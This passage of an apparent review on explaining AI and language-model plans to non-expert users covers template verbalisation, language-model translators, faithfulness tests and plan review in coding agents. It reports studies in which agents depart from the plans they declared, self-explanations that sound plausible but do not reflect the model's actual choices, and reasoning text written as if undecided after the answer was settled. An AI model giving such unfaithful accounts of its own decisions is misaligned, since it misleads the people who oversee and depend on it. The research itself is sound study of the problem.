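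The underwater study is also a poor guide to explaining plans because its reasons were guesses about what the vehicle might be doing, and only one of them was right. People who saw only the most likely guess could later see the system change its answer completely. A planner's reasons usually work together, as the two limits that stop T3 do, so leaving one out makes the answer wrong, not just uncertain. The study's reasons also came from an expert who watched recorded missions and said what the vehicle was probably doing, which makes the method easy to apply to any vehicle but doesn't guarantee faithful explanations.

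### How much truth to give up for clarity

Researchers who favour simplification argue that a complete explanation is useless if nobody can follow it. In the travel experiment, nine of the thirty people given the full model ran out of time or failed the check, compared with three of those given the simplest version. Most questions also depend on only a small part of the task, so leaving out the rest need not make the answer less accurate.

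On the other side of the debate, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues warn in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that users may infer incorrect information that an explanation never stated. They propose pairing explanations to prevent this. Their work concerns predictive models, but the dispatcher who infers that T3 can cross the bridge makes the same kind of mistake. That mistake is more likely in complex tasks, where the software leaves out more and the user is less able to notice.

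Much of the disagreement depends on whether the user can ask another question before acting. A dispatcher planning tomorrow's routes can suggest T3 and learn about the weight limit with no harm done, but a driver about to leave may not learn about it until reaching the bridge. The driver has less time to read a full explanation and less chance to correct a wrong impression, so time pressure strengthens both the case for simplifying and the case against it.

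The evidence is better for cutting steps and irrelevant actions than for cutting reasons. Removing irrelevant actions saved readers time without clearly reducing their accuracy, but in both studies of completeness, people who received too few reasons understood less. A sensible compromise is to keep every reason that could change the user's decision and mention any other limit that could matter next. For T1, the explanation might be "The meat would spoil on the way round by the grocer, and going over the bridge takes ten minutes longer. The bridge also has a weight limit." The weight limit isn't needed to answer the question, but mentioning it could stop the dispatcher from sending T3 over the bridge tomorrow.

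## Turning the explanation into plain language and checking that it stays true

Planning software produces its reasons as lists of actions, facts and goals, but a dispatcher needs sentences. Templates that turn these lists into sentences rarely add anything false, though the text becomes hard to read as plans get longer. Language models write readable text but can give reasons that had no part in the plan.

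### Building sentences from templates

In a planner's output, a drive might appear as "drive T2 depot grocer". Canal, Krivić and colleagues, in *PlanVerb* (2022), turn such lines into English with the help of tags. For each type of action, someone who knows the planning model writes down a verb, a subject and the phrases that can follow, such as "from" and the starting place. The program then works through the plan:

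1. It separates the steps by who carries them out.
2. It joins repeated steps. Loading the cereals and then the meat becomes "load the cereals and the meat", and a drive from A to B followed by one from B to C becomes a drive from A to C via B.
3. It follows causal links backwards from the actions that achieve goals and adds them as reasons. The driver loads the meat in order to unload it later at the butcher.
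4. It fills in the tags, puts the verbs in the right tense and connects the parts with stock phrases.

Settings control whether the text covers the whole plan or only the steps that involve one object, and whether it gives no reasons, some reasons or every causal link.

Canal and colleagues showed 42 people a step-by-step list and a summary of the same plan for a pair of office robots. Only the summary gave reasons for the actions. After reading the summary, more than 80% of participants could say why particular actions were in the plan, compared with about half after reading the list. However, the summary stated many of the reasons participants were asked for, so the survey mainly shows that people can find a reason when the text states it. Participants also wanted reasons that went beyond causal links.

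With templates, every statement comes from the plan or the planning model. But the sentences are only accurate if the tags are, since a wrong verb in a tag would produce the same wrong sentence every time. They can also be incomplete. At most settings, PlanVerb leaves out some causal links to keep its sentences short.

The sentences can still be clumsy. In one, a robot puts something down "to achieve the goal of the paper being at the kitchen counter". Length is a bigger problem. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) generated comparisons of plans from an ontology, a formal record of the kinds of things in a task and how they relate. Although the task was simple, with a person and a robot inspecting twelve computer-drive cases, the most detailed comparisons of two plans averaged 1,789 words.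 In a short companion paper, *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations*, they estimate that listening to one would take 12 minutes.

### Using language models as translators

Fouilhé and colleagues use language models to improve the wording without giving them the reasoning. Planning software finds the plans and the goal conflicts, and language models only translate between the user and that software. Suppose a parent's current plan includes the sports match but not cooking:

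1. The parent types "How can I find time to cook dinner?" or clicks on a suggested question.
2. A language model identifies this as a "how" question about the cooking goal.
3. If the question contains a new goal, another language model writes it as a formula. For example, "never bring kids shopping" becomes a rule that the children are never at the store.
4. The interface shows the parent how it has interpreted the question.
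5. The explanation software computes the answer, which here is the set {match}.
6. Another language model receives the question in both forms, along with the relevant conflicts and corrections, and writes "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

The language model in step 2 can answer questions about the interface directly. It sends follow-up questions straight to step 6, so the answers use earlier results, with no new computation.

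In step 4, the user can catch a misunderstood question. A badly worded answer is harder to catch, because a user who knew enough to see that it was wrong probably wouldn't have needed to ask.

### A trial with 131 people

Fouilhé and colleagues tested this interface on their family-day planning task, in which participants looked for the most valuable combination of goals from a set of 19. People in the template group chose questions from a menu and read standard answers.

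| | Language model (66 people) | Templates (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who reached 27 | 10 | 9 |
| Average number of questions asked | 11.4 | 22.8 |
| Average time spent | 13.9 minutes | 14.0 minutes |

The difference in scores is not statistically significant, but scores varied so much that the trial could have missed a real difference of about a point. People with the language model asked half as many questions, but one question could trigger several queries. For example, "Can I enforce any other goals?" made the software check every missing goal in turn. On average, their 11.4 questions led to 41.7 separate queries.

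The language-model group rated the explanations significantly higher for helping them improve their plans and for making the task easier. As in the earlier experiments on goal conflicts, such ratings are weak evidence of better understanding. In this group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), but motivation may explain both.

In a pilot study, lay users struggled to think of questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues added suggested questions. In the main study, 62% of the language-model group's questions came from these suggestions.

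The researchers also checked 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that the software had translated 91 correctly. Accuracy may be lower for questions in users' own words, since suggested questions are probably easier to translate. In most of the errors, the software either requested clarification unnecessarily or treated a new question as a follow-up. Treating a new question as a follow-up is more worrying because the user then gets an answer without the computation it needed.

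Fouilhé and colleagues did not test whether the answers were correct. They considered the accuracy of the summaries outside the scope of their paper, but a mistake there could do the most harm. The last language model has to turn sets of goals into "drop both" or "drop either", and confusing the two would produce a fluent sentence with the wrong advice. They also switched off the translation of new goals, so that everyone had the same task, and tested only one task with lay users. The results therefore show that people liked the interface and could use it, but not that its explanations were faithful.

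### Shortening a formal account

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite their long comparisons, instructing it to shorten and simplify the text while keeping the meaning. The most detailed comparisons shrank from an average of 1,789 words to 132, which takes less than a minute to hear, and a standard readability score rose from 48 to 85.

The evidence that the meaning survived is much weaker. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in the original and the rewritten text, and found an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this measure ignores word order, so "T2 is faster than T1" and "T1 is faster than T2" would get a similarity of 1.

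One of their examples shows how shortening an explanation can drop a detail. The original comparison classifies one plan as typical and the other as atypical, and the first rewritten version keeps both facts. When the user asks for something shorter, the new version still describes the first plan as typical but leaves out that the second is atypical. A supervisor looking for unusual runs would need that detail, though it might not matter otherwise.

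### Explaining a learned policy through its decision path

A learned policy has no list of reasons to translate, so Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, first train a decision tree to imitate the policy. To explain an action, they follow the tree's yes-or-no tests from the top to that action and have a language model put this path into words.

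One study tested GPT-4's explanations in a simulated search-and-rescue task where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents explored every room before helping anyone, while others dealt with problems as they found them. In certain situations both strategies led to the same next move, so the move alone did not reveal the strategy. For 20 such moves by agents that explored first, GPT-4 identified the strategy 90% of the time when it had the decision path. Without the path, it got none right, even with examples of the agent's behaviour. It tended to describe every agent as one that helped immediately, which is what most people would expect a rescuer to do. Even with the path, GPT-4 identified the agent's immediate goal in only 35% of these cases.

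Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 university students to predict an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The students did significantly better with the language model's account of the decision path than with no explanation or with a template version of the same path. They did about as well as with explanations written by a human expert. Getting a second try may explain some of the improvement over no explanation, but it doesn't explain the advantage over the template. This suggests that good wording can help people use information they already have.

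The students could not reliably tell when an explanation contained invented facts. In interviews, some said they had accepted explanations that didn't match the agent's strategy because those explanations would have made sense for a different agent. Designers therefore can't rely on users to catch false statements. The decision path can also be misleading, because the tree only imitates the policy and may reach the same action for different reasons.

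### Testing what the explanation implies

A more direct check is to work out what an explanation predicts and see whether it happens. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this from Crafter, a game in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. They trained one policy to look for diamonds, another to collect as many items as possible, and a third to avoid attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 questions about these policies, ten of them about what a policy plans to do next.

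A language model reads each explanation and writes five predictions about how the policy would act if something in the game were different. Software then makes each change and runs the policy. The faithfulness score is the share of predictions that come true. A language model also scores the explanation for fluency.

| How the explanation was produced | Faithfulness, plan questions | Fluency, plan questions | Faithfulness, all questions |
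|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| With analysis tools but no checking | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| With tools and a general review of the draft | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| With tools and a test of each doubtful claim | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.46 |

When the language model worked alone, its answers to plan questions were almost perfectly fluent, but only about one prediction in six came true. Asking it to review its own draft made little difference. Splitting the draft into separate claims and testing the doubtful ones on the policy helped. For example, to test the claim that the player makes a stone pickaxe to get iron, the software can remove the iron from the game. If the player still makes the pickaxe, the claim fails and the software removes or rewrites it.

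Even with these tests, fewer than half of the predictions came true. The improvement may also look larger than it is, because the method checks its claims much as the benchmark scores them. Each explanation faces different tests, so one that makes a few simple claims may pass more easily. Kim and colleagues used a fairly small language model from 2025, and stronger models may do better. They did not test whether people understood the policies better. The checks also more than doubled the amount of text the language model had to process.

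The same idea should work well for a planner that has an explicit model, because software can change the model and plan again. Krarup and colleagues already test causes by removing a detail and checking whether two plans then have the same cost. But each test takes another planning run, so on a long mission there may be time to check only the claims most likely to affect the user's decision.

### Rebuilding the facts from the text

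Tests of behaviour may miss a wrong name or number that has no effect on the prediction. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, propose a round trip to catch such errors. One program turns a formal record into text, another rebuilds the record from the text alone, and a third compares the two. If C is the original record, C′ the rebuilt one, and F(·) the set of facts in a record, then

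Soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

Completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

Soundness is the share of rebuilt facts that are correct, and completeness is the share of original facts that are recovered. The studies of how much detail to include use these terms differently. Suppose the original record has four facts: T1 is unrefrigerated, T1 can cross the bridge, the meat lasts 21 minutes, and the road by the grocer takes longer than that. If the only facts rebuilt from the text are "T1 is unrefrigerated", "the meat lasts 21 minutes" and "T1 is too heavy for the bridge", soundness is 2/3 and completeness is 1/2.

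Rodriguez and colleagues tested this on 420 certificates, which are formal proofs or examples showing whether a financial process follows its rules. An explanation passed if the certificate rebuilt from it contained no wrong facts. The best of 16 pairs of general language models passed 76.1% of the time. Their typical errors were misspelling a name, leaving items out of a long list, and giving a fact the wrong role. A small model trained for this task passed 90.0% of the time, partly because it copied names directly from the certificate.

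This comparison favours the small model because the software could try up to 37 versions of its text and often chose one using the round-trip check itself. The best single setting passed only 61.7% of the time. The small model also did worst on certificates with several interleaved lists, where it is easy to put a fact in the wrong place. Plans with several vehicles or crews may cause similar errors.

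The rebuilding program made mistakes with 3.6% of the reference explanations, so the round trip will sometimes reject good text. It may also pass an ambiguous sentence if the program happens to pick the intended meaning. Pairs using the same language model for both jobs usually did better than mixed pairs, perhaps because a model is good at interpreting its own wording. A different model, or a person who hasn't seen the original, is therefore a stricter test.

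### Checking one sentence before the dispatcher sees it

These methods can be combined into a short procedure:

1. Split the draft into separate claims, including any that a reader would naturally infer.
2. Compare every name, number and stated fact with the planning model.
3. Test each claim about what would happen, or why, by changing the model and planning again.
4. Correct or remove any claim that fails, and remove or clearly mark any that can't be tested in time.
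5. Give the new text to someone who hasn't seen the original answer, or to a different language model, and compare what they conclude with the facts.

Suppose the dispatcher asks why the planner chose T2 over T1, and a language model drafts this reply: "We're sending T2 because T1 isn't refrigerated, so the meat would spoil."

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T1 isn't refrigerated | Look it up in the planning model | True |
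| The meat would spoil in T1 | Forbid T2 and plan again | False: T1 can deliver it in time over the bridge |
| Spoilage is why T2 is better | Remove the spoilage limit and compare the trucks | True: both trucks then take 32 minutes |

The draft sounds right and gives the correct cause, but it would make the dispatcher think T1 can't do the job. If T2 broke down, the dispatcher might cancel deliveries that T1 could still make. A corrected version is "T1 could make both deliveries, but it would take ten minutes longer because the meat would spoil on the quicker road by the grocer."

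Every claim in that sentence is true of T1, but a reader in step 5 might conclude that the meat would spoil on that road in any truck, including T2. Adding "without refrigeration" prevents this: "T1 could make both deliveries, but it would take ten minutes longer because, without refrigeration, the meat would spoil on the quicker road by the grocer."

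## Explaining plans made by language models

When a language model writes the plan, there may be no planning model to query. Suppose the dispatcher describes the delivery task to a chatbot in ordinary sentences, and it answers with a plan to send T2 by way of the grocer. The dispatcher can ask for a plan without T2, but the same language model writes that plan too, with no guarantee that it works or is the best alternative. The language model also gives the reason for choosing T2, and the dispatcher has nothing independent to compare that reason with.

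### The plan, the reasoning text and the explanation

Many language models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats chains of thought and free-text explanations as separate forms with different strengths and weaknesses. A planner also produces a plan, which needs to be distinguished from both.

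| Text | Delivery example | What may be wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | Take T2 to the grocer, then to the butcher | The agent may do something else |
| Reasoning text | T1 has no refrigeration. The bridge is quicker to the butcher, but then the grocer comes last. Wait, T2 avoids the problem | The model may have settled on T2 before writing it |
| Explanation given afterwards | T2 is best because its refrigeration keeps the meat fresh | It may be a sensible reason that played no part in the choice |

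Sun also distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people. Language models are very good at writing plausible explanations, but a plausible explanation can still mislead its reader.

### How well language models plan now

The strongest language models can now reliably solve simple planning tasks. Several earlier studies had found that language models could not, so until recently the main worry was the plan itself. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new tasks based on an international planning competition, and later added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks were far harder than those in earlier tests, with up to 477 blocks to stack instead of five. The researchers checked every plan with a separate program, and also replaced all the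 names with random strings to see whether the models relied on the meaning of words such as "truck".

| Planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The results varied a lot by type of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems about tightening nuts with spanners, but only 16 of the 45 about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Any valid plan counted, however inefficient, and the tasks had no durations or quantities such as fuel. The delivery task has durations, and its user wants the quickest plan, so these results are weak evidence of how well a language model would handle it.

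Smaller and older models still plan badly. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), four open models with up to 72 billion parameters solved none of the logistics problems. Stronger models can also plan worse when given irrelevant options. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), adding unnecessary tools cut GPT-5's correctness from 77% to 55% when it planned the whole task at once, but only from 85% to 79% when it planned one step at a time.

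Corrêa and colleagues gave the models a formal description of each task, so there was a planning model to query. When a task is described in ordinary sentences, a language model can act as a formalizer and write the formal description first. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a system that works this way on four sets of older planning problems. GPT-5.4 did much better with the system than alone, solving every problem in three of the sets. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% either way, so the formal description didn't improve its accuracy, but it still gives users something to check an explanation against.

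If a language model picks T2 and other software then shows from a formal model that T2 is quickest, that justifies the plan but doesn't explain what led the language model to choose it. The difference may not matter to a dispatcher who only wants to know whether to send T2, but it should matter to someone who has to predict the language model's choice next week.

### Agents that depart from their own plans

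Explaining an agent's stated plan is of limited use if the agent then does something else. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using three open models on web browsing, software repairs and simulated household tasks. Each agent wrote a plan and then worked as usual, choosing each action in response to what it observed. Software checked whether the agent carried out the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

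Oota and colleagues report that agents kept to the plan in only 22–45% of runs on three of the four benchmarks, though their detailed results include one model at 12%. On the fourth, a set of web tasks, agents kept to the plan in 42–68% of runs. They followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, agents kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

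These percentages are rough. Two people who judged 100 of the runs agreed with each other only modestly (κ = 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the software agreed with them about as well. Leaving a plan can also be sensible, for instance if the bridge turns out to be closed. When Oota and colleagues made one of the models, DeepSeek-V4, follow a plan without revising it, it succeeded in 56% of household tasks, not much more than the 48% when the plan was only advice. Software that split the task into subgoals and delegated each one raised this to 84%. Trying several plans and keeping the best result raised it to 92%, though the extra attempts account for some of that.

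When another language model rated the plans for the household tasks, its ratings also barely correlated with whether the agent succeeded (r was never above 0.18). People have similar trouble judging plans. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) examined 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful of two plans. One question asked about a director's notable works, and users preferred the plan to look for the "biggest box office hit". That plan led five of them to the wrong film, but its flaw was hard to see until someone carried it out.

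A non-expert who gets an explanation before the work starts also needs a follow-up that lists what the agent did differently and why. Without it, a dispatcher who was told that the cereals would go first may wrongly believe that they did.

### The dispute over self-explanations

Researchers disagree about whether a language model's explanation of its own decision can be trusted. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. An observer saw one answer and predicted the model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, first without the model's explanation and then with it. If A₀ is the observer's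 accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.25.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. They helped more than explanations from another model that had given the same answer, even when that other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models know some things about themselves that outsiders don't.

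But 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it would not actively intervene, but it swerved when the men and women were swapped.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They argue that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, that asking for an explanation can change the answer, and that models tend to tell people what they want to hear. They also consider the usual tests of faithfulness unsuitable. Those tests typically remove or alter words in the question and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Herrewijnen and colleagues have three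 objections:

- The same question can get different answers on different runs, so one changed answer proves little.
- A trivial edit, such as removing a comma, can change the answer.
- A model may ignore the question's details and answer from general knowledge, so removing a detail may have no effect.

Their opinion paper reports no experiment, so it has no figures to compare with the 0.11–0.37. They also use a footnote to set aside tests based on prediction. Mayne and colleagues avoid some of the problems by using real records instead of artificially edited ones, but they are still open to the first objection because they recorded only one answer per question.

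The two sides mean somewhat different things by "faithful." An explanation can help people predict a model's choices without describing the process behind them, just as knowing that a driver always takes the scenic route helps predict her route without explaining why she takes it. Mayne and colleagues have good evidence that explanations have predictive value, though not that the stated reasons caused the choices. Their evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no information about their own decisions.

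It is also weak evidence about plans. The observers were other language models, not people, and each decision was a single yes or no based on a short list of facts. A plan has many connected decisions, and changing one can affect the rest.

Still, the same kind of test is easy to try on a plan. Suppose T2 is in the workshop and a language model sends T1 over the bridge, explaining that the meat would spoil on the longer way round by the grocer. The dispatcher can ask for a new plan, this time with meat that lasts 30 minutes. The meat would now survive the 28-minute trip to the butcher by way of the grocer, so the explanation implies that the model should send T1 that way and save ten minutes. If the model still chooses the bridge in several attempts, spoilage probably did not determine its choice.

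### Reasoning text on harder questions

A language model's reasoning text comes before its answer, so it might seem a better source than an explanation written afterwards. Whether the reasoning becomes less faithful as questions get harder depends on what researchers measure.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a model had settled on its answer but kept writing as if undecided. They trained small programs to read the likely answer from the model's internal activity, and compared this with what another language model could infer from the text so far. On fairly easy knowledge questions, the programs could often read the answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the answer mostly became clear in the text and the internal activity at about the same time. Larger models also reached their answers earlier,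 so text that reflects real reasoning in a small model may not do so in a large one.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted a mistake into a model's reasoning and had the model continue from there. The small model Gemma 2 nearly always ignored the mistake and answered correctly on school arithmetic, but it often ended up with a wrong answer on hard reasoning questions. The kind of mistake also differed between the two, but further tests with matched mistakes showed that difficulty mattered far more.

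Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, checked whether a model's written steps justified its answer. They trained very small models on artificial maths problems in which software can verify every step. On problems like those in training, correct answers almost always came with valid reasoning. On harder problems, many correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Over half of the invalid texts had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, an error a casual reader would probably miss.

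| Measure | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between internal answer and text, DeepSeek-R1 (0 = they keep pace) | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| Inserted mistakes that led to a wrong answer, Gemma 2 | 3.9% | 40.9% |
| Correct answers with invalid reasoning, purpose-trained models | Close to none | 31.6% |

A model may not need its written reasoning to answer an easy question, so that reasoning reveals little about how it got the answer. Its answers to hard questions depend more on the written reasoning, which is also more likely to contain mistakes. A tidy chain of reasoning is therefore poor evidence of how the model chose T2 for a routine delivery. It is better evidence for a long mission, but someone has to check it for mistakes.

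How much the written reasoning affects the answer also varies between models and within a single text. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), individual steps were necessary for the answer less than 18% of the time in general-purpose models, but 74–88% of the time in OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that steps after the first 70–85% of the text had little effect on the answer or made it worse, so a reader who skips to the end may be reading the least relevant part. All of these studies used questions with a single answer, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to plans.

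### Text for the model and text for people

Faithful reasoning text may still be a poor explanation. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning text about the order of events. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on raw text from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers then showed each kind of text to 25 people.

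| Kind of text | "I could follow each step", out of 5 | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| Raw DeepSeek-R1 reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of that reasoning | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps generated by an algorithm | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The text that trained models best was the hardest for people to follow. People liked the algorithm's steps most, but those were among the least useful for training. These results are ratings, so they don't show which text led people to correct conclusions. But other studies also found that raw reasoning is hard to follow. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) described it as too long and repetitive, and lost track when the model corrected itself. *ReTrace* (Felder, 2025) found that people understood a model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort from interactive diagrams than from the raw text.

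A summary or diagram is better for non-experts, but it might leave out the step where the model considered T1 and wrongly ruled it out. Designers should keep the original text so that a specialist can check the summary against it when the decision matters.

### Reviewing a plan before the agent starts

Software developers already face this problem daily. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can write a plan for the developer to approve before the agent changes any code. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners about these plans. Six skimmed them or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One had got used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

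Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, which has the agent write its plan in a fixed structure. The plan lists the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each, the main decisions and the alternatives it rejected, what it couldn't inspect, and how to check that each stage is finished. Waypoint collapses details that only the agent needs. The developer can comment on any part, reject an assumption or add a check, and the agent revises the plan.

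Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager they had never seen, one with Waypoint and the other with their coding agent's ordinary plan mode. The agents later carried out all 32 plans without supervision.

| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| Separate questions, requests and comments | 83 | 54 |
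| Requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Sense of control, out of 5 | 4.13 | 3.25 |
| Willing to let the agent carry out the plan, out of 5 | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Developers' requirements that the agent followed | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |

The differences in time, control and willingness were statistically significant. But developers did no better with Waypoint on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan, although 15 of the 16 felt that it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. Such a short quiz could easily miss a modest improvement, but greater confidence without a measurable gain in understanding is still a reason for caution, because people might be more willing to approve a bad plan if it is well organised.

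The last row of the table is encouraging, but it may be due as much to how the agents worked as to how people reviewed. Waypoint also instructs the agent to check each requirement as it works and record the evidence. All 32 finished versions passed the researchers' basic tests, including one from the ordinary plan mode that had left out the web and mobile changes in the accepted plan. That plan gave the researchers something to compare the result with.

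### What a non-coder could take from Waypoint

None of Waypoint's main headings depends on programming. A dispatcher could ask a language model to set out a delivery plan in the same way:

| Part of the plan | Delivery example |
|---|---|
| Assumption with a source | Meat lasts 21 minutes without refrigeration (butcher's instructions) |
| Assumption without a source | T2 is back from the workshop. If it isn't, the plan fails |
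| Decision and rejected alternative | T2 by the grocer, because T1 over the bridge takes ten minutes longer |
| Not checked | Today's road closures |
| Sign that the job is done | The butcher has fresh meat by minute 32 |

The dispatcher can phone the workshop even without knowing anything about planning. This is a quicker and more useful check than reading a page of fluent reasoning. The list of unchecked items also points to questions the dispatcher might not have thought to ask, and the dispatcher can use the last row to judge the result even if the agent departs from its plan.

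Nobody has tested this with non-coders. Felder and colleagues' participants were familiar with coding agents and could inspect the code behind an assumption. A dispatcher can check facts about trucks and roads, but not the inferences the planner draws from them. On a ten-stop day, software with a formal model of the task needs to check a claim such as "T1 takes ten minutes longer", because a language model's statement that it has done the sum is not enough.

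## Choosing what to say, and when, during a complex mission

A developer can spend 18 minutes reviewing a coding agent's plan because the agent waits for approval. But when a dispatcher has trucks on the road, the mission continues while they read the plan, and the plan may change before they finish.

Plan changes are normal during a mission. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) note in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* that activities on NASA's Curiosity rover took 28% less time on average than predicted. With several vehicles, more than one plan may change at once. The user often can't see the scene. According to *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, a thesis from Heriot-Watt University, remote robots also have limited bandwidth for sending reports, and many users have limited technical understanding of them.

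### What each choice costs

Designers have to decide when to explain, whether to wait for a question, which decisions to cover and how much detail to give.

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The user can still object | The plan may change first |
| During the action | Covers what is happening now | Competes with the mission for attention |
| After the action | Covers everything that happened | Comes too late to change it |
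| On request | Interrupts nobody | The user has to notice something to ask about |
| Unprompted | Reaches users who missed a change | Interrupts users who didn't need it |
| Every decision | Leaves nothing out | Users may stop reading |
| Only surprising decisions | Takes less time to read | The software has to guess what will surprise the user |
| More detail | Gives the user something to check | Takes longer to read |

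Answers given on request also have to be quick. In the home-energy trial, computing an answer took almost two minutes on average, which would be too slow for a driver approaching a junction.

### Underwater vehicles

Gavriilidis and colleagues at Heriot-Watt have worked on reports for people supervising underwater vehicles. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* (Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a 16-step mission to map a structure on the seabed, inspect a rock and turn a valve. Before the mission, the team's software describes the starting state, the goals and the plan. During the mission, it announces when each action starts and ends. If something fails, it reports the type of fault, the severity of its threat to the mission (high, standard or low) and the new plan.

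One of the reports reads "auv has started moving from wp0 to wp10". This is faithful, but a non-expert would also need to know where wp10 is and why the vehicle is going there. The risk level is more useful to them because it shows whether a fault matters.

Explaining more before the mission could leave less to explain during it. *Supporting Explainable Planning and Human-Aware Mission Specification for Underwater Robots* (Lindsay, Ramírez-Duque and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, still in development, that helps operators specify a mission, explains the plan and lets them explore alternatives.

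*Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation* (Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on 21 people from the robotics industry and universities, only three of whom were unfamiliar with autonomous vehicles. Participants watched videos of simulated vessels and answered multiple-choice questions with three options each. In one of three conditions, captions gave reasons for the vessel's behaviour unprompted. In the other two, participants chose "what if" or "why not" questions to ask.

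| Correct answers about | Captions | "What if" | "Why not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vessel's decisions | 100% | 55% | 76% |
| Locations | 47% | 77% | 78% |
| The vessel's internal state | 68% | 56% | 36% |
| All topics | 76% | 60% | 70% |

Captions worked best for decisions, while asking questions worked better for locations, so operators may benefit from having both. But the captions appeared unprompted and also had different content from the other explanations, and either difference could explain the results. Participants in every condition beat the 33% expected from guessing, but they could also learn from the videos, so this doesn't show that the explanations helped.

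In a separate test of preferences, participants chose short explanations based on experts' templates 70% of the time and a language model's text 15% of the time. The templates had an advantage because each scenario offered two explanations based on them and only one from the language model. Most participants also knew the field, as in the earlier underwater study whose results favoured brief reasons.

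### Swarms of small drones

When several drones are flying, explanations can arrive faster than anyone can read them. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) studied this with simulated search missions. They first showed 26 students on a drone software course a design that displayed a detailed box each time a drone changed its behaviour. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students couldn't understand or check them all.

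The researchers then put a short message beside each drone on the map, giving the event and the drone's response to it, such as flying lower and slower in mist. The detailed box, now with camera images, appeared only when the drone's software had low confidence in its decision.

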